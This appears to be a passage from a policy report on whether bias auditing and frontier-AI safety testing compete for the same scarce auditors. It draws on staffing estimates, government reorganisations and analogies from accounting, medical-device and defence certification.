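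Losing 7.5% of its people could damage the bias-audit field more than that figure suggests. If 15 of the 20 bias auditors who could test frontier models left, the field would keep 185 people but only five of those best equipped to test a language model for bias. An employer might find someone to calculate impact ratios from past hiring records as easily as before, but struggle to find an auditor to test its interview chatbot.

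A bias-audit law could draw on safety testers in the same way. Suppose it creates 50 posts, and psychologists, economists and data scientists from elsewhere fill 45 of them. Suppose also that there are 170 safety testers, roughly the technical staff of the four best-known organisations, and that half of them could do a basic bias audit. Although 85 testers could move, only five posts would be open, so safety testing would lose at most five people, or 3%. Even that loss is unlikely, because many testers would have to take a large pay cut.

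The formula counts only existing auditors who change jobs. It leaves out a graduate who joins METR instead of a bias-audit firm, and a bias auditor whom a consultancy hires to replace someone who left for safety work.

Auditors can also work for the other field without changing employer. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a general auditor could bring in an AI auditor as an outside expert. If a bias auditor spent 11 weeks of a 44-week year on such work, bias auditing would lose a quarter of a post, but records of job moves would not show the loss.

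The number of bias auditors is uncertain. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which only 37% of people who described themselves as practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. If that were true of the 200 hypothetical auditors, 74 would have audit experience, and losing 15 of them would reduce that group by about 20%.

### Higher costs without any job moves

A safety law could make bias audits more expensive even if no bias auditors left for safety testing. Some generalists, such as data scientists who can test language models, are useful to both fields. When safety organisations offer these people higher salaries, bias-audit firms have to pay them more to keep them.

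Suppose a data scientist at a bias-audit firm earns $150,000 and completes 11 audits a year, so each audit costs about $13,600 in salary. If a safety organisation offers $180,000 and the firm matches it, the cost per audit rises to about $16,400. The firm could charge clients $2,700 more per audit or accept a lower profit. It could also avoid the increase by cutting the time for each audit from four weeks to three and a third. New York's law sets no minimum number of hours, so the shorter audit might still satisfy it.

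The safety organisation also pays more, because it now has to offer over $180,000 to hire that person. An industrial psychologist's pay at the same firm would hardly change, because few safety organisations want to hire one.

*AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) argues that competition for qualified auditors can make AI audits slower and more expensive. It gives no figures for fees or wages and treats AI auditing as one field, so it doesn't show that safety work has raised the price of bias audits.

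The effect is probably small for most staff. Fifty new safety jobs would barely change the pay of data scientists in general, because many other industries hire them. The few who also have audit experience and know how to test a language model would see the largest pay rise.

### Did New York's law take people from safety testing?

Frontier-safety testing was a much smaller field when New York's law took effect than it is now. But by the earlier rough estimates, the law's audits needed only 3 to 30 full-time auditors.

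The fairness auditors do not seem to have come from safety testing. None of the 11 audit providers whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had a listed background in testing frontier models. Several also sold other services, so audits could be part of an existing job and not require a new one.

Some of the six data scientists and software engineers in the sample might have gone into safety testing if there had been no bias audits. But they could also have worked for a bank, a hospital or a software company. Safety organisations were competing with all of these employers, so a law that created so few jobs would have made little difference to their hiring.

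### Are the new safety audits attracting bias auditors?

Demand for safety auditors is too recent to have had much effect. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies in the White House Accord are still hiring outside auditors and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Illinois's audits are more than a year away. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI came from organisations that already studied frontier models.

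Some of those who want to do the new audits come from outside both fields. Desai's firm, Schellman, built its business on cybersecurity assessments. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion article by another auditor, calls for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. An auditor who expected a severe shortage would have less reason to fear being undercut. Both auditors could gain from rules that exclude their rivals. If firms like theirs win many of the contracts, fewer of the new jobs will be left for bias auditors.

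Other writers expect a shortage. Bramwell (2026), in *Column*, describes the Illinois law as requiring an audit from a profession that does not exist. Irwin reports that too few people have the skills for a stronger system proposed in Massachusetts, in which independent verification organizations would see models in advance and could question AI companies. Employers who can't find safety testers might well look for bias auditors who could learn the work. That would be a reason to expect auditors to change fields in future, but it isn't evidence that any have.

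A few auditors could easily move from one field to the other unnoticed. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI companies usually negotiate outside assessments under strict confidentiality, and the public sometimes doesn't learn who did them. From 2028, a researcher could look for such moves by comparing the names in Illinois's audit reports with the staff of bias-audit firms.

### Do researchers work in both fields?

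Co-authorship of academic papers is indirect evidence of how often people cross between the fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics, which includes fairness research. They found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field.

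In the same data, 51% of authors with at least two papers had worked on both safety and ethics, which can make the fields look much closer. But Roytburg and Miller count anyone whose papers contain at least one keyword from each field, and many people could meet that test without being able to run either kind of audit.

The links between the fields also depend on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the network, the share of collaborations that crossed between the fields fell from 17% to 9%. If auditing is similar, hiring away a few people who understand both fields could do harm out of proportion to their number.

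*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers by how far each engaged with the other field. The model placed 95.4% of them in a category called "disengagement". This need not mean hostility, since a paper on hiring software may have no reason to discuss biological weapons. Only 59 papers made a substantial attempt to connect the two fields' concerns.

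Both studies are some evidence against frequent movement between the fields. But they measure what researchers write and who they write with, and an auditor may never publish a paper. A data scientist could also move from a bias-audit firm to METR without having written about safety.

### What governments changed in 2025

Governments can shift effort from one field to the other by reassigning their own staff. In 2025 the British and American governments both made bias a lower priority in their AI institutes, but their official announcements don't mention moving staff from bias work to safety testing.

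The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, excludes bias from the institute's new focus, yet in it the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had.

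If that is right, the institute had few bias specialists to reassign. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. Kyle also announced a new team to study criminal misuse of AI but did not say where its members would come from.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" that a government agency had dropped its focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. A narrower remit can shrink a field even if nobody changes jobs, because the agency now has less reason to hire bias specialists. Its Societal Impacts team still recruits social scientists, though, so it remains open to some people with a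 suitable background.

Safety work was also under threat in the United States. In February 2025, Axios reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was preparing to cut 497 people, which would gut the AI Safety Institute it housed. In early March, NIST dismissed only 73 employees, all probationary, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in offices that ran the government's semiconductor programme, and none were technical staff, so that round of cuts took no technical testers from either field.

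NIST also changed its instructions to outside researchers who worked with the institute. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". This account comes from EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a March 2025 WIRED report. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, was not surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plan to survive. WIRED could not establish whether the new wording would change most researchers' work. Because NIST dropped safety and fairness together, the change is poor evidence that one had displaced the other.

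The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and stayed within NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI the job of testing AI for risks to national security, especially those involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The statement includes nothing about discrimination or moving staff.

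A month later, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy AI models with "ideological agendas", among which he included diversity, equity and inclusion. The White House also planned to remove references to diversity from federal AI guidelines, according to Michigan Public (2025). These decisions gave companies less reason to pay for fairness work to satisfy the government.

In May 2026, NIST reorganised the group of more than 280 outside organisations that had advised it. One of the six new task groups has "bias effects" in its name, but it works with an intelligence research agency on making language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis, a different task from testing whether hiring software treats women fairly. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

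Members of NIST's earlier AI consortium may have moved from fairness to security work, but outsiders can't tell. NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

The government may also have restricted safety testing. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing the results of its frontier model tests. This would make the testers' work less useful to anyone outside government, though it would not reduce the number of testers.

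In employment records, a bias auditor who left because official demand fell may look the same as one recruited by a safety organisation. The difference matters for policy because stronger enforcement of discrimination law might bring the first auditor back, but limiting safety organisations' hiring would not.

### Who pays for the work

Competition for money could also affect staffing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe AI safety and AI ethics as competing for funding and attention, but note that the two communities have different funding sources. If separate donors support them, a new grant for safety testing does not necessarily reduce funding for fairness research.

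Roytburg and Miller trace part of the difference to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Its interest in existential risk has strongly influenced AI safety. They don't compare how much donors give to each field. Anyone doing so would have to separate grants for research, campaigning and auditing, and decide how to count "responsible AI" grants that cover both fields.

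METR relies on donations, while bias-audit firms such as DCI and BABL AI sell their services. A foundation that switched its funding from fairness to safety would therefore do more harm to fairness researchers at universities and nonprofits than to the firms that audit hiring software.

Such a switch could eliminate more jobs than it created. Suppose a donor moves $1 million a year from fairness research to safety testing. Before other costs, that sum would pay eight data scientists at the US median salary, but only three people at METR's lowest advertised salary. Eight people would need new jobs, and perhaps none would be qualified for the three new ones.

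Government budgets for safety testing are modest too. IFP, a think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million in 2026 and considered it too small for the centre's tasks. At METR's lowest salary, that would pay about 52 people, with nothing left for computing or offices.

### Rivals, separate markets or a common rival?

People who see the two fields as rivals can argue that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts talent and money from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". The loss could occur when a student chooses a career, a foundation chooses a programme or a legislature chooses what to regulate. The argument therefore doesn't depend on auditors changing jobs, and a count of job moves would miss these losses.

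The argument is weaker if the people or money would not have gone to fairness anyway. A security engineer who joins METR would probably otherwise have taken another security job, and a donor who worries about engineered pandemics might have given the money to biosecurity. The argument is strongest for early-career generalists, because they could join either field and may go where the funding is.

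The fields are also probably mostly separate labour markets, since most specialists in one can't do the other's work. Higher demand for infrastructure engineers, for example, has little effect on the job offers an industrial psychologist receives. Consistent with this, joint research is rare and there is no sign that New York's law affected safety testing.

Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Bias auditors who retrain for frontier safety testing may therefore also have to keep learning new methods. But the two groups of auditors may not stay separate, because bias auditors who learn to test general-purpose models for employers will find it easier to move into safety testing.

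AI companies may compete with both fields for auditors more than the fields compete with each other. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to make AI developers accountable, commenters said there were too few people to evaluate AI systems, according to NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024). Anthropic commented that the talent for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, "currently resides within private AI labs".

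Anthropic was describing its own industry, and its comment is more than two years old. But METR's recruitment from AI companies in 2026 is consistent with that comment, and the companies can use their shares to keep such people.

AI companies have fewer openings for bias auditors, so other employers may hire more of them. The International Association of Privacy Professionals told NTIA of a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the number of people ready to do the work. The association sells a certificate in AI governance, so it benefits when employers believe this. Still, a bank can use a bias auditor's skills directly to check its own lending software, whereas METR would first have to find out whether the auditor could build a test for a frontier model.

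## What happened when other laws suddenly raised the demand for auditors?

After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the auditors of US public companies much more work, nonprofits paid more for their audits and more private companies went without an accountant's report. The Act's new audit requirement covered neither group, so this is the clearest evidence from another profession that an audit mandate can harm clients it doesn't cover. Shortages can also last for years. The EU tightened its medical-device rules in 2017, and in early 2026 most certification bodies still took more than a year to issue a new certificate.

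### Sarbanes-Oxley and the clients it did not cover

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires the auditors of public companies to report on internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, as well as on the accounts. This requirement took effect in 2004 for larger companies. The Act also created a regulator to inspect these auditors.

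Duguay, Minnis and Sutherland (2019), in *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets*, studied nonprofits and private companies, which often used the same accounting firms. The nonprofits in their sample each spent at least $500,000 a year in federal grants, so they had to be audited whatever the cost. The researchers followed 8,123 of them between 2000 and 2009 and compared those whose auditors took on section 404 work with the rest.

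Fees in the two groups had moved in parallel before the new work began. Afterwards, nonprofits with busy auditors paid an additional 5.4%, and their chance of changing auditors more than doubled. The true effect may be larger because, as the researchers point out, busy firms may have hired staff away from the others, whose clients would then have suffered too.

A shortage of staff explains the pattern of fee increases better than the possibility that the new regulator made auditors more thorough. The researchers compared nonprofits whose financial years end at different times. Most American companies end theirs in December, so auditors are busiest in the first months of the next year. Nonprofits with a December year-end buy the same kind of audit as other nonprofits, but their fees rose more. The difference shrank after 2006 and was no longer statistically significant by 2009, as more accountants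 entered the profession.

Private companies could respond differently because no law required them to hire an accountant. In records of about two million financial statements that borrowers had given to banks, the share that an outside accountant had audited, reviewed or compiled fell by 6.3 percentage points between 2003 and 2005, or about 12% of its earlier level. More borrowers gave the bank a tax return or figures they had prepared themselves.

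The use of full audits barely changed. Reviews, in which the accountant makes limited checks, fell by 4.7%, and compilations, in which the accountant puts the accounts together without checking them, fell by 8.4%. The overall share returned to its long-term trend by 2010, about six years after section 404 took effect.

Some changes outlasted the shortage. In 2013, firms with more than 100 public clients audited 6.1% of the nonprofits in the sample, compared with the 16.4% they would have audited if the pattern from 2000 had held. Smaller firms took over much of this work, and the number of firms with at least five nonprofit clients rose from 54 in 2003 to 68 in 2013. Nonprofits therefore had more auditors to choose from, though many had to switch firms.

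### Europe's medical-device bottleneck

Manufacturers can't sell most higher-risk medical devices in the EU without a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to assess such devices. The EU's 2017 rules increased the demand for assessors by requiring new certificates for devices already on sale. At the same time, the rules reduced the supply by making notified bodies apply for approval again.

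The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, shows that supply recovered slowly. The applications and certificates in this table are running totals for Team-NB's members, which made up most of the approved bodies.

| End of year | Approved bodies | Applications to members | Certificates from members | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
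| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 | 11 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 | 19 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 25 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 34 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 46 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 54 |

The gap between applications and certificates does not measure the backlog exactly, because some applications only ask for changes to an existing certificate and one application can lead to several certificates. But the bodies clearly could not have met the original deadline. In November 2022, *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reported that more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were going to expire. The EU responded in March 2023 by moving the main deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

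Waits for certification remain long. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveys all notified bodies for the European Commission. In February 2026, 51% of those that had certified both a manufacturer's quality system and its product typically took 13 to 18 months to do so after signing a contract, and another 41% took longer. A new EU regulation sets a maximum time for each step. I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* lists these limits, which add up to 260 days if the steps follow one another.

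Manufacturers cause part of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half the applications they received were complete. In the institute's previous survey, 48 bodies said manufacturers had asked to submit technical documents late, and 46 of those said this had disrupted their schedules. A lack of staff or other resources accounts for only 30 of the 524 reasons the bodies have recorded for refusing applications, though that figure leaves out manufacturers that gave up before applying.

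By the end of 2025 the staff shortage seemed to be easing. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) found that 48 of the 52 bodies were accepting new clients. Notified bodies together, including those for diagnostic tests, had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time assessors, counting contractors. Team-NB reported that its members' assessment staff fell in 2025 for the first time in more than ten years, by 8% among employees and 21% among contractors. However, the institute's survey, which covers more bodies over a shorter period, found a 4% rise in employed assessors in the second half of the year. Another rush is possible before the new deadlines, because 22 bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had finished moving to the new rules.

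Much of the known harm was to manufacturers that the rules covered. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* describes a study by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules' complexity. The effect on fees is harder to establish because only 16 of the 53 notified bodies have a system that can provide data on certification costs.

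There is little sign that notified bodies abandoned other work. Many also certify companies against ISO 13485, a voluntary quality standard for device makers. Team-NB reported 18,349 valid certificates in 2021 and 21,142 in 2025. The average per member fell by about 16%, but this may only be because newer members are smaller. These counts are also weak evidence of whether work outside the mandate suffered, because many manufacturers use the standard to help them meet the EU's rules.

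### Disputed numbers in US defence contracting

The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires many contractors to have an outside firm assess how they protect sensitive information. People disagree about whether there are enough assessors, and the available estimates come from compliance companies.

LowerPlane (2026) reports about 600 assessors in March 2026 and cites an industry estimate that 2,000 to 3,000 were needed. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* says assessors completed 125 certifications in February but could have completed 1,496. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) also attributes the bottleneck to unprepared contractors. It counts 279 new certifications in June, the largest monthly increase since the requirement began to take effect in November 2025.

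These estimates depend heavily on how many assessments one assessor can complete. If 600 assessors had each completed one a month on their own, they could have done June's work twice over. If they had worked in pairs, they could have completed only 300, and June's work would have kept almost all of them busy.

The department was due to start requiring outside assessments more widely on 10 November 2026, but has paused that step while it reviews the costs for small businesses, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. The pause makes prospects less certain for anyone who trained as an assessor in expectation of that date. Adding assessors quickly is also of limited use if their competence isn't properly checked, and the department's inspector general has found weaknesses in how the programme vets assessment firms, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification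 vetting, heightening compliance risks*.

### A comparison of nine auditing regimes

Governments could also hire frontier auditors directly. To estimate how many they might need, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the US and one in the EU. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

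The researchers rated each industry as low, medium or high on several measures. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how hard a company's claims are to verify, and how sensitive the information is. They also looked at who designs each audit, collects the evidence and judges it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work themselves where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market.

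For seven of the regimes, the study gives the number of public staff who work on audits. It then scales each number to an AI industry with US revenue of $25 billion, the study's figure for 2024.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
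| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU may need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. They call this a first, simplistic estimate. Their method scales 40 people in nuclear cybersecurity up to as many as 2,000. Because the estimates scale with AI revenue, they would all double if revenue doubled, even if there were no more developers to audit. The study describes how existing regimes divide the work but does not measure which regimes work well.

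If a US agency hired 300 staff, which is at the low end of "hundreds", and 70% of them were technical, it would need 210 technical people. That is more than the roughly 167 at METR, Apollo, Transluce and the UK institute combined.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests, such as those that involve national security or require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could review companies' governance and security, and run standard tests that need only a model's answers. If governments followed this advice, public agencies would compete for staff mainly with METR and AI companies, while private firms reviewing governance would be more likely to hire bias auditors.

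### Which lessons apply to AI auditors?

Accountants could easily move between public companies and nonprofits because they had the same licence and much the same training. This is partly why section 404, which applied to public companies, affected nonprofits so quickly. AI auditors are less interchangeable, so a frontier audit law would probably take up a smaller share of bias auditors' time than section 404 did of accountants' time.

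The difference between how nonprofits and private companies responded probably carries over to bias audits. If fees rose, an employer that needs a bias audit under New York City's law would have to pay more, find another auditor or stop using the tool. At the hypothetical fee of $20,000, a rise of 5.4% would add $1,080, which few employers would notice. A company that wants a bias audit only as a precaution could cancel it, and hardly anyone would know, because few such audits are public.

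Illinois's audit duty begins on the same day for every developer that already meets its conditions. If those developers all want their first audits in the same months, they could create a busy season like the one in accounting, even if there are enough auditors for the year as a whole.

Licensing slows recovery from a shortage of auditors because newcomers must qualify first. AI auditors need no licence, so their supply could grow faster than that of financial auditors did after 2004, but the newcomers might be less capable. *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* (Breuer, Le and Vetter, 2023) found that financial audit mandates increased the number of auditors but lowered their average pay. The new demand came from smaller companies with little reason to want an audit, and smaller audit firms with less experienced staff met it. Many employers covered by New York's law also have little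 reason to want an audit.

A licence doesn't guarantee enough auditors either. In some European countries more financial auditors are retiring than joining the profession, according to ICAEW's *Is the world really running out of auditors?* (2026), although one British audit head says recruitment is getting easier.

The notified bodies' experience applies mainly where auditors need government approval before they can start work. Neither New York City nor Illinois requires this, and California's approval scheme is voluntary for developers, so slow approvals there would not keep a product off the market as they can in Europe. That would change if a later law required both that auditors be approved and that developers be audited.

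## How could the supply of auditors grow, and would both fields gain?

Accountants and security assessors could probably expand the supply of AI auditors fastest, because they already know how to review a company's controls. They would help frontier audits more than bias audits. People who can design tests of frontier models will stay scarce for longer, because newcomers learn mainly from the few who already do this and AI agents can take over only part of that work. Bias auditing may gain least, because some of the main plans for new auditors leave out fairness.

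### Courses, fellowships and training at work

Courses and certificates are the easiest remedy to start. Faveri and colleagues describe two certificates that existed by 2024 and included training in AI auditing, one in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and another for people who audit algorithms. A data scientist could learn New York City's impact-ratio formula in a day, so a course of a few weeks could prepare recruits for the simplest bias audits. It would help much less with getting records from a reluctant software vendor or building a simulated network for a hacking test.

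British firms seem to rely little on courses to train AI auditors. The UK government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre for data science and AI, to find out which skills these auditors need. The government reports that firms train their own auditors because few courses are of practical use and the relevant ones are expensive. Governance auditors need more leadership and strategic skill, while technical assessors need to know more about complex AI systems, so a single course is unlikely to suit both.

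On-the-job training takes up experienced auditors' time. Suppose a firm hires five beginners, and each needs a day a week of an experienced colleague's help for a year. That adds up to five days a week, so the firm loses the work of one full-time experienced auditor. If the beginners work at half speed, they do the work of two and a half auditors, so the firm gains only one and a half in the first year. Once they are trained, the firm gains the work of all five if they stay.

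Organisations that test frontier AI for safety recruit partly through research fellowships, which some of METR's staff held before joining. In programmes such as MATS, newcomers who can already code or do research spend about three months on a project with an experienced AI safety researcher. These mentors have the same skills that testing organisations are short of, so a programme can't double its intake without taking more of their time. Fellows can also join an AI company afterwards, which increases the number of safety researchers but not the number who are independent.

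Brundage and colleagues see universities as a large and promising source of frontier auditors. They doubt that the field can quickly find enough disinterested auditors without academics. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors often have the technical skills and would benefit from the money and experience. With some training, they could work on audits part-time. Some may later want jobs at the companies they audit. To limit conflicts of interest, the paper calls for a waiting period for people moving between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction.

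### Accountants and security assessors

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which a licensed accountant reports on how well a company's controls protect its systems and data, with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that involves quarterly technical tests. The partners are still piloting it and expect a full launch in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

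This division of labour could let a small number of testers cover many more audits. Suppose four testers need three months to do a frontier audit without help. If accountants can do three-quarters of the work, each audit needs only one tester, and the same four testers can cover four audits at once.

Firms that assess data security are already moving into AI auditing. Schellman, which Avani Desai runs, was the first firm AIUC authorised to audit against its standard. Sensiba, an accounting firm that also carries out simulated attacks on clients' systems, has provisional accreditation for the same work. Sensiba's earlier move into certifying companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, gives a rough idea of how long this takes. ANAB, an American accreditation body, first approved a firm to do that work in September 2024 and approved Sensiba eight months later. Larger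 firms are interested too, and PwC UK (2025) launched a service that gives independent assurance over companies' AI controls.

Frontier developers will probably gain more from these newcomers than employers that use hiring software will. The Illinois audit is mainly a review of controls, which an accounting firm could probably lead. A New York bias audit requires no such review. AIUC-1 covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, and Schellman's description of it doesn't mention fairness.

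Accountants may compete for bias audits. The *Journal of Accountancy* article "A New Frontier" argues for using accountants to evaluate AI, and its main example is software that reads CVs. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, says there that a company would want assurance that such software isn't biased against protected groups. An accounting firm that hired an industrial psychologist could offer that assurance to clients whose accounts it already knows.

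The main objection is that accountants can't do the technical part. Their licence requires them to have the necessary expertise on the team, which for AI includes understanding computer code, data security and testing. Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY told the journal that an auditor and an IT professional should assess the risks together. If ten accounting firms each want two people who understand frontier models, they will need 20 recruits. For comparison, METR lists 25 technical staff. Converting accountants therefore relieves the shortage of control reviewers but adds to the competition for testers, unless the firms share experts or train their own.

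Nearly everyone who recommends this route would profit from it. An AICPA employee wrote the journal's article, Schellman sells the certification, and AIUC certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them. Schellman also notes that "experts from Anthropic" founded AIUC, so AIUC might have to work harder than other firms to show that it could examine Anthropic impartially.

### Accreditation for one field or for both

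Brundage and colleagues want the AI evaluation field to set up an accreditation programme with several tiers. All auditors would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or evaluating models' abilities. An organisation could gain accreditation if it had enough qualified staff and a system for checking the quality of their work. Governments might require this accreditation before accepting an organisation's audits in public contracts.

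People without accreditation could still take part in a limited role, for example by doing technical analysis. This matters for supply because a biologist needed for only three weeks is unlikely to sit an exam first. It would also help newcomers learn. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC, which would be well placed to earn accreditation and win the work that required it.

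None of the proposed endorsements is for fairness. A single scheme could cover both fields if it kept the shared foundation and added specialities for bias auditors. The right-hand column below only illustrates what those specialities might be.

| Part of the scheme | Frontier auditors, as proposed | Bias auditors, a possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | AI systems, audit methods, ethics | The same |
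| Endorsements | Capability evaluation, alignment, control of AI systems, information security, cybersecurity, biosecurity | Discrimination law, validation of hiring tests, bias tests of language models |
| Roles without accreditation | Technical analysis | Statistical analysis, interviews with applicants |

The UK Cyber Security Council already uses this structure. It has one standard of competence for the whole profession but recognises separate specialisms within it, so an employer can see both that a candidate is competent and which work the candidate can do. If AI auditors had a single certificate without specialisms, a client might accept an expert on hiring tests as a judge of biological risks.

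A joint scheme would also make it easier to change fields, because a shared foundation might raise the share of bias auditors who could do safety work. The overall supply of auditors would then be more flexible, but bias-audit firms could lose more people to employers that pay better. Bias auditing would gain only if the scheme attracted newcomers to the field or if safety testers moved into bias auditing, which is unlikely given the difference in pay.

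*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that such a system, if badly designed, could neglect the harms that most affect people or protect AI companies more than the public. If accreditation covers only catastrophic risk, ambitious young auditors will have one more reason to choose frontier safety testing.

The UK government's plans are broader but slower. Its 2025 roadmap promised a consortium of professional and standards bodies, which would spend its first year working on a voluntary code of ethics and preparing for a profession. The consortium would also help define the skills the work requires. It would certify or register individuals only after these steps, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance. The government thinks creating a regulated professional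 body immediately might be premature, since there is no agreement yet on what the profession includes.

The government also considered certifying particular methods, such as a bias audit or a risk assessment. This might help bias auditing sooner than frontier-safety testing, because an international standard for measuring bias already exists. But certification can be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey which found that certifying cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost. A certified method is also hard to change, which would be a particular problem for tests of frontier models.

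### Does registration shrink supply first?

Registration can reduce supply if it requires more than a form and a fee. Suppose a city has 40 bias auditors who each complete 11 audits a year, or 440 in all, and employers need 330. The city then introduces an exam that takes six weeks of study, and ten auditors decide not to take it. The other 30 have 38 working weeks left in the year and complete nine and a half audits each, or 285 in all, which is 45 fewer than employers need. The next year, the 30 auditors can complete 330, which is just enough.

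Whether the exam was worthwhile depends on which auditors left. If the ten were the auditors who accepted made-up data, employers lost little. If they were economists who did two careful audits a year and didn't think an exam was worth the trouble, the city has reduced the supply of audits without improving their quality. A transition period that let existing auditors keep working while they studied would spread out the loss.

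The same exam could do more harm to a field with fewer people. If each of METR's 25 listed technical staff spent two weeks preparing for an exam, METR would lose 50 weeks of work, more than a tester works in a year. California's registration of auditors, which starts in 2029, involves no exam, so it should remove few auditors, but it will do little by itself to prove their competence.

Fear of lawsuits can also reduce the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than the developers they examine and could face claims out of proportion to their fees. A company might sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. Auditors might then refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where their work is most valuable. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. This could bring in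 existing experts without new training, although a carelessly written law might leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

### Careful auditors and cheap ones

Patrick Sullivan, a vice-president of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues in a Federal News Network opinion article that a credible market needs rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Suppose a careful auditor charges $20,000 for a bias audit that takes four weeks, while a careless one charges $8,000 and finishes in a week. The client saves $12,000 by hiring the careless auditor, who also earns more per week ($8,000 compared with $5,000). If the law accepts either report, the careful auditor will have trouble staying in business.

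Faveri and colleagues, writing in Tech Policy Press, describe a similar race among organisations that train and certify auditors, which can compete for students by making their courses shorter, cheaper and easier to pass. A rapid increase in certified auditors could therefore mean only that standards had fallen. The researchers want policymakers to set minimum requirements for training and certificates, and to fund some of the training with grants.

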